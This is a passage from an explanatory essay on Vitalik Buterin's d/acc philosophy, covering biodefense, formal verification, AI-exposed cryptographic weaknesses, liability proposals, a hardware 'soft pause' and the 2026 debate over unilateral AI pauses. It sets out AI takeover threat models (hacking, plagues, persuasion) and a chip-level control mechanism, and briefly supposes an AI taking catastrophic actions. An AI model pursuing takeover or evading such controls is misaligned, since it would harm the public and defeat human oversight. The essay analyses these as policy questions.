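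A simple calculation, which isn't in the essay, illustrates the idea. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, a single case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of transmission. If filters and lamps in buildings prevent 40% of infections, each person infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. This doesn't require tracking down the infected, ordering them to stay at home, or knowing who released the virus. The last point matters to Buterin because an engineered plague, unlike a nuclear missile, might never be traced to its makers. For outbreaks that spread anyway, he imagines automatic detection followed within a month by an open-source vaccine that local factories can make and people can take as a nose spray.

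In cyber defense, Buterin is encouraged that most cryptocurrency has stayed put for over a decade, even though anonymous thieves could take hundreds of billions of dollars if they could hack into the wallets. He credits recent progress to isolated security chips in phones, browsers that keep web applications away from a user's files, and hardened operating systems. A wallet with social recovery combines security with decentralization. Its owner names, say, five friends, any three of whom can together restore access if the phone is lost, so the owner doesn't need a bank that could freeze the account. Cyber defense also includes zero-knowledge proofs such as those in Zupass. Email, by contrast, had poor defenses against spam, so users came to depend on a few large providers, and it is now very hard to start a new one.

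Info-defense deals with misinformation and similar threats. Buterin's main example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter that lets users attach corrections to posts. If 90 left-wing users and 5 right-wing users approve of one note, and 40 from each side approve of another, Community Notes favors the second. That note has fewer approvals in total, but the system rewards agreement among people who usually disagree. Buterin also likes prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI trades at 70 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 70%, which helps readers judge the latest rumor. Buterin admits that most such markets attract too little trading to be reliable, and suggests that AIs could trade in them.

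Buterin separates cyber-defense from info-defense by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, with scams falling in between. If someone empties a wallet, nearly everyone agrees on who did wrong, so engineers can build the protection into software. People often can't agree on who is spreading misinformation, so info-defense has to draw on the judgments of a large group, and its designers have to decide how to combine them.

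Buterin concedes that he could be "justifiably accused of shoehorning" some of this into defense. Polis, for instance, maps the opinions of a divided community to find statements that all its factions accept. It helps well-meaning people agree but doesn't protect them from anyone. He calls this democracy acceleration, so the d in d/acc covers two related programs, defense and democracy.

### What d/acc adds to an older idea

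D/acc aims to promote technologies that favor defense and discourage those that favor offense, an approach it takes from differential technology development. Buterin refers readers to a 2022 explanation of the idea by researchers at the University of Oxford. He tells effective altruists that d/acc is a rebranding of their idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

That emphasis can lead to different choices of technology. A supporter of the older principle might favor a world agency that monitored every biology laboratory, because it would reduce the risk of an engineered plague. D/acc favors clean air, which protects people without giving anyone the power to watch them. Buterin also addresses d/acc to people who build things for a living, and tells them to build profitable things but to choose more carefully what they build.

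Nearly all of Buterin's examples are things to build, and he says much less about discouraging dangerous technology. Apart from a tentative question about banning the most advanced AI research, he doesn't explain who would hold back offensive technology or how. If nobody does, defenders have to outpace attackers who are also accelerating.

### Which technologies count, and who pays

Buterin acknowledges that people will classify some technologies wrongly, and that a technology's role may change over time. He considers nuclear weapons offensive and nuclear power neutral. In his view, unclear cases don't discredit the principle, just as people can value freedom while disagreeing about whether taxes reduce it.

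Nielsen thought the difficulty went deeper, because most technologies are in some sense dual use. Many countries with nuclear weapons, for example, describe them as defensive. He considered a simple rule, that a technology is offensive if one group can use it to kill people in another and defensive if the group can use it to save lives. But a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, and that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. He found it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though this is also tricky in disputes over information, where people who mislead others often sincerely believe they are doing it for the good of those they mislead.

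Nielsen's objection is most serious for software, because a program that finds security flaws is equally useful to people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more depends on who uses it first and how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems respond.

He also asked who would pay. Safety is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they paid for it, so companies tend to supply too little. Buterin doesn't specify how the market should change. Nielsen mentioned carbon pricing as a comparison and floated a tax on AI companies for the harm their products do. He observed that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

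Balvi shows that d/acc was still far from solving the problem of funding defense in 2023. Its money came from an accidental windfall, which is not a funding model, and the open-source rule makes it harder for inventors to earn the profits that Nielsen wanted to increase. Buterin says d/acc accepts government intervention where changing the culture doesn't work, which leaves room for subsidies. Nielsen doubted that appealing to developers' values would be enough, but such appeals have continued. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organizations called for cyber defense to become "an immediate leadership priority", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

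### Proofs against hackers

Buterin's best hope for cyber defense is formal verification, in which a programmer states exactly what a program must do and proves mathematically that it always does so. A computer checks every step of the proof.

A program that moves *x* coins from one account to another should never change the total number of coins. Suppose the program reads both balances, subtracts *x* from the first, adds *x* to the second, and saves the results in that order. This works for any two different accounts, and a tester might try a million pairs without finding a fault. But if Ana has 10 coins and sends 3 to herself, the program first saves her balance as 7 and then overwrites it with 13, creating 3 extra coins. An attempt to prove that the total never changes will fail on this case, so the programmer finds the bug before anyone can exploit it.

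Writing such proofs used to take too much expert labor for most software. AI can now do much of this work, and nobody has to trust the AI, because the computer rejects faulty proofs. On 18 May 2026, Buterin responded to claims that AI bug-finding would make secure code impossible. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* quotes him as having "a much more optimistic take", and AI-assisted verification was a major reason. He suggested verifying a system's critical core and confining the less important parts in sandboxes, where a fault can do little damage. In September, he again rejected the idea that AI hacking meant doomsday for cybersecurity, according to Singh's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* (2026).

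Security auditors are starting to use formal verification more, according to Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), though the consultancy itself sells audits. The method also has limits, which Buterin himself has stressed, according to Bankless. A proof can rest on an assumption that nobody examined, and it doesn't cover flaws in the hardware or in neighboring systems.

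Attackers can use AI too, and they can strike before programmers have verified their code. In April 2026 Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said defenders had about six months before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caught up with the leading models at finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. After that, he warned, every ransomware gang would be able to find and exploit bugs at minimal cost.

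zkSecurity, a firm that reviews cryptographic software, argues that most attackers adapt faster than most defenders as the cost of finding and exploiting bugs falls. If attacks rise for that reason, the rise won't show that defense is technically impossible, only that many organizations are slow to adopt it. Buterin's optimism applies mainly to new code written by careful teams. A hospital running ten-year-old software gets little from it until someone pays for the replacement, which is Nielsen's objection again.

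### When the mathematics weakens

Verification also can't help if the cryptography is weak. A proof that a program correctly applies a signature scheme assumes that signatures are hard to forge, and in 2026 AI began to undermine some assumptions of this kind.

In July an Anthropic AI system, working with a human researcher, found a shortcut for attacking HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was considering to protect against quantum computers. CyberScoop reported that the attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, so keys would have to double in size to provide the same protection. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026), Buterin said on 8 October that lattice-based cryptography particularly concerned him because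 AI might find weaknesses that mathematicians had missed. He also cautioned people against rushing to move their funds between wallets.

A more urgent problem emerged on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and kept the details secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they moved the upgrade of their own systems forward by years, to the first half of 2027. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the announcement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

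The next day the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, told people to treat the elliptic curve BN254 as insecure. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point to itself *k* times is quick, but working out *k* from the result should be practically impossible, so *k* can serve as a secret key. Tornado Cash, an application that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide where money came from, depends on BN254. Anyone who broke the curve could forge a proof of a deposit and withdraw other people's money. The foundation advised users to withdraw their funds over the coming weeks. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considered the curve vulnerable to today's computers, though the blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe.

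Buterin was less comfortable about the blockchain. The computers that validate Ethereum's transactions sign with another curve, BLS12-381. According to Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, he now described that curve as "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". Ethereum's developers have shifted their plans toward cryptography based on hash functions, which give an attacker much less mathematical structure to exploit than curves or lattices do. In the simplest version, Ana picks two secret numbers and publishes the hash of each. She reveals the first to sign "yes" or the second to sign "no", and a forger would have to reverse the hash function. But each pair works only once, and a realistic message needs hundreds of pairs, so the signatures are large.

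EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* reported on 7 December that Buterin still thought AI was unlikely to break existing algorithms completely. He expected some systems to need longer keys, which would make them slower. If he is right, defenders can recover as long as they finish upgrading before attackers find the same weaknesses. The companies' early warning improves the defenders' chances.

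But the warning came through an arrangement in which two companies and a government know the weaknesses and everyone else has to trust their judgment about what to disclose. D/acc is supposed to make that kind of arrangement unnecessary. Buterin based his assessment of the curve that protects his own blockchain partly on what he called unverified "whisper networks".

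## How d/acc was received and revised, 2023 to 2026

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, posted Buterin's essay there the day after it came out. He wrote that much of it resonated with him but that he had conflicting feelings about the attempt to create an ideology. Journalists focused more on the essay's connection to that month's disputes. Fortune tied it to Andreessen's manifesto, while Unchained, a crypto publication, treated it as a response to the rift at OpenAI. Unchained also welcomed Buterin's return to the headlines after years in which "bombastic, performative" figures such as Sam Bankman-Fried had crowded him out.

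80,000 Hours overstated how well AI "doomers" received the essay when it introduced its 2024 interview with Buterin by writing that both they and effective accelerationists had found it basically reasonable. Many readers on LessWrong liked the essay, but one asked how anyone could unite behind a 10,000-word manifesto. Another pointed out that d/acc left out everyone who thought that, besides speeding up good technology, some technology had to be slowed down or paused. A third, who had praised d/acc as a banner for both camps, clarified that they meant it had been worth attempting, not that it had succeeded.

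The claim is harder to check for e/acc. Sriram Krishnan, then at Andreessen's firm, gave Buterin comments before publication, which shows interest but not agreement. In his follow-up essay, "d/acc: one year later" (2025), Buterin described the responses as largely positive. He also complained that some people had adopted the label without the defensive part, including some who called themselves d/acc but gave their focus as "OFFENSE".

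In 2023, an accelerationist could endorse the essay without accepting any particular limit on AI, because Buterin hadn't proposed one.

### Events, products and money

Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people found companies, started a defensive technology program called def/acc in 2024. It was an early attempt to get private investors to fund defense, though they still have little reason to fund public goods.

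The Zuzalu circle mostly took up d/acc through events. The first major one, d/acc Discovery Day, took place at Devcon in Bangkok on 14 November 2024. The schedule (Devcon, 2024) lists crypto security, public epistemics (how a society works out what is true), biological defense, neurotechnology and longevity, decentralized AI, and physical resilience. The day ended with a half-hour discussion, *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado are both economists. Hanson is a longtime skeptic of AI doom, and Dourado writes about growth.

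Buterin was delighted that people from such different fields seemed to enjoy each other's work. He contrasted the day with the long operas he had to sit through at school, which he knew he was supposed to appreciate. His praise isn't independent, since he helped organize the day, but bringing together vaccine researchers and cryptographers was part of what he wanted d/acc to do. Two later pop-up cities, ZuVillage Georgia and Zuitzerland, adopted d/acc as a theme, which shows that the name had caught on in the circle but not that it had led to research results.

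The technical progress Buterin listed in January 2025 included open-source vaccines, wider recognition of the value of clean indoor air, a breakout year for prediction markets, and zero-knowledge proofs in government IDs. These developments are real, but most of the work began before he coined the term "d/acc". Balvi had been funding vaccines and air quality since 2021, and Community Notes was already running when he praised it in 2023. Buterin says that people who had worked on these technologies for years were becoming more aware of each other, but he doesn't claim that d/acc caused the progress.

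In the 2025 essay, Buterin gives pop-up cities a more specific use, as places to test defensive technologies. He argues that many of these technologies only work on groups, so they need a group willing to try them, and that crypto communities are good testbeds because they adopt things early and often live together. His example is Cursive, a modest application that, like Zupass, has real users, including residents of Edge City, a Zuzalu offshoot, in Chiang Mai. It relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Two residents can each submit an encrypted list of interests and learn which ones they share, without revealing anything to the computer that compares the lists.

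Buterin's own contribution on funding is a method called deep funding. He thinks people are bad at judging what a project is worth to humanity. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Jurors in deep funding therefore answer narrower questions, such as whether library A or library B contributed more to a given application, and by how much.

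Suppose donors give $1,000 to the software behind a wallet. Jurors decide that A contributed three times as much as B, so A gets $750 and B gets $250. If they also decide that B owes half its value to an obscure library C, then B and C get $125 each. C would probably have received nothing if funding depended on popularity. People can't make all the comparisons needed, so jurors answer a random sample and anyone can submit an AI model that fills in the rest. The models are then combined in the way that best fits the jurors' answers. This method could fix some of the problems Buterin had seen in quadratic funding, but it only divides money that someone has already given.

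### Three years to AGI

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. Critics thought it might take three years to reach AGI, AI that can do roughly anything a person can, and another three to reach superintelligence. People could build defenses if strong AI were fifty years away, but vaccine factories, verified software and clean air in every building would not be ready in six years. On that schedule, somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous technology, and Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered only "vague appeals" on that point. He illustrated the passage with a chart of people's AI timelines from Zuzalu.

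Buterin remained wary of regulation. California's SB-1047, the most prominent AI bill of 2024, would have required safety tests for models that took over $100 million to train. He rejected the complaint that it threatened open source, since the threshold was so high. He thought the bill's real flaw was that its drafters had tailored it to the technology of the time. DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million, and other developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. He also expected governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considered the most likely source of a catastrophe.

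Buterin's first proposal was legal liability, because making whoever causes harm pay for it doesn't depend on how people build AI. He preferred to start with users, who decide what an AI does. Liable users would favor products that stay under their control, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", over AIs that act on their own. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, but he argued that the average customer of an AI company could pay a good deal and would demand a safe product. He also accepted liability for developers and for deployers, who offer AI as a service. He described this as a tax on control, requiring people who keep control of what they build to use some of that control for the public's benefit.

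Liability deters ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes. A company worth $100 billion might sell a product with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Buterin concedes that liability doesn't apply to militaries.

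Buterin's more original proposal was to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a disaster. This would give every company and laboratory a reason to secure its systems, which is the aim of d/acc. A hospital with ten-year-old software would have to replace it, but one that couldn't afford to might go bankrupt.

### The soft pause

If something more "muscular" than liability proved necessary, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He calls this a soft pause. Governments would prepare the mechanism in advance and use it only at a critical moment, for example when an AI close to superintelligence started taking actions that risked catastrophe.

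One version would put a small trusted chip in all new industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop unless it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The same signatures would work on every machine, so the signers couldn't switch off one country's machines while leaving another's on. Buterin suggests that the hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would prevent the signers from sending them secretly to a favored customer.

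Laptops and phones would be exempt. Buterin likes that the weekly check would be a nuisance, because people would then resist extending it to their own devices. He also thinks the all-or-nothing design would make it hard to exempt militaries, though this holds only if inspectors can enter military data centers and no government makes its own chips without the lock.

He distrusts central control, yet his proposal would let three institutions shut down most of the world's AI. They would be much less dangerous than the international consortium he rejected in 2023, because they couldn't build a superintelligence, spy on anyone or choose who gets to continue. But any one of them could stop everything by refusing to sign. If each had a 5% chance in a given year of refusing for a bad reason, such as a political quarrel, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If any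 two signatures were enough, the chance of an unwanted halt would fall below 1%, but stopping in a real emergency would take two refusals instead of one. By requiring all three, the proposal puts being able to stop ahead of avoiding mistaken halts.

Timing is a bigger problem. The lock only works on hardware that has it, so installation would need to start years before the emergency. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and all new hardware has the lock from today. Old hardware would make up half the total after one year and an eighth after three. A 90% cut would become possible after a little more than three years, and a 99% cut after more than six. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years would need installation to begin almost immediately, long before the warning signs meant to justify a pause.

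Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do now. The pause is meant to buy time to finish the defenses. He lists three ways an AI might take over, by hacking computers, by releasing a plague or by persuading people to trust it or distrust each other, and matches them to cyber defense, biological defense and info-defense. His proposals largely answer the critics who said d/acc had no way to slow AI down, but only if rival governments agree to slow down. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has since put Buterin's essay on a reading list.

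Buterin also rejected a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept limits. Buterin thought that this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization, and that any limits should apply to everyone equally.

### "Contra Scott on SURA"

In 2026 he had the same argument with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist writers, whom he admired much more. Alexander published "Against SURA" that autumn. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that AI companies worried about catastrophe should stop even if their rivals don't, and that their worried employees should resign and warn the public. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) set out Alexander's reasoning and disagreed with it. Alexander's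 first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He doubts it will happen, so he wants to protect the fallback, Plan C, which he thinks SURA would ruin.

In his reply, *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November, Buterin (2026) summarized Plan C as follows. The companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. If their lead is nine months, they have at most nine months to solve the problem.

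Buterin compared Plan C with a jingoistic tweet by an American entrepreneur. He found Alexander far wiser and more careful in tone, but thought the two plans were "basically the exact same thing", since in both the argument is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He argued against Plan C using Alexander's own writing from the 2010s, which praised "asymmetric weapons", such as honest debate, that are stronger in the hands of people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for everyone. Buterin considers racing symmetric too, because people in every company and every country can believe that they are the responsible ones. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argues that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each might see the others as the threat it had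 to beat.

This is close to d/acc's preference for defensive tools. Buterin doesn't use the term "d/acc" in the opening parts of the essay, where he argues against Plan C. EconoTimes connects his later proposals with d/acc without quoting him, so the term may be the reporter's.

Those proposals include a defense of open-weight models, which had become a diplomatic issue. In July, as Lawfare recounts, a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the output of someone else's, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Supporters of open weights replied in an open letter, quoted by Willison, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Buterin sympathizes with the open-weight laboratories and has trouble taking the label "distillation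 attackers" seriously. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) gives two of his reasons, that public weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and that they give more people access to defensive tools. He also doubts that the companies' plans to share their wealth would give people in other countries any legal claim to it.

Open weights clearly decentralize AI, but it is much less clear that they favor defense. Criminals can download a model as easily as a hospital can, and nobody can recall it afterward. In 2025 Buterin criticized supporters of decentralized AI who paid too little attention to defense. He seems aware of the problem, because he ends the 2026 essay by asking what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and open weights. One of his suggestions, a "transparent sandbox", would split a model's weights among several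 jurisdictions so that no organization held the complete set. Like the soft pause, this depends on several parties having to cooperate.

The dispute over open weights also affects Plan C, because every month by which open-weight laboratories close the gap leaves the leading companies one month less to work on safety. Buterin welcomes the narrowing gap because he doesn't trust any company with a large lead. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) argued instead that careful companies can take on expensive monitoring and delays only if they are well ahead. He wrote that if they paused, less careful companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

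Alexander replied to Buterin within days, and Pace (2026) quotes part of the reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander says he supports bargaining first, and his first two choices are a pause agreed to by everyone and a pause agreed to by the most careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he sees no reason to press the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

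This is a good answer to the charge that Alexander simply wants to race. It also exposes a gap in Buterin's position, since a principle that everyone ought to follow gives no guidance for when others won't. But the comparison with Ukraine depends on outsiders being able to see who invaded whom. In the AI race, the companies and their friends decide which companies count as careful. Nor does Ukraine's army endanger the whole world, as a careful company's superintelligence might. Pace prefers the example of a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and to restore democracy afterward.

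In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) offers a way around part of the dilemma. A leading company could stop its capability research, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead but would not give up competing, and its rivals could show whether they were willing to stop. Irving admits that such conditions rest on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

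Buterin's view on stopping has shifted since 2023, when he complained that "you should just stop" gave AI developers nothing to do. According to EconoTimes, he now considers resigning and speaking out a reasonable choice for people who think their work is too dangerous, as are quieter options such as leaving with dignity or working purely for social benefit. The shift doesn't seem to come from a greater fear of extinction. In an interview with the podcast Silicon Valley 101, published in Chinese as 网易's *对话Vitalik* (2026), he put the chance of human extinction at about 0.1, close to his earlier figures, and said it was hard to be more exact. He also said that if AI became dangerous during a third world war, people would think only about winning.

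Buterin has also moved away from the best-known advocates of a pause. In 2021 he became the largest donor to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023. He gave it cryptocurrency, which he recalls it sold for $400–600 million. The institute came to focus on AI and political action. Buterin asked it to work on a wider range of dangers, but it refused.
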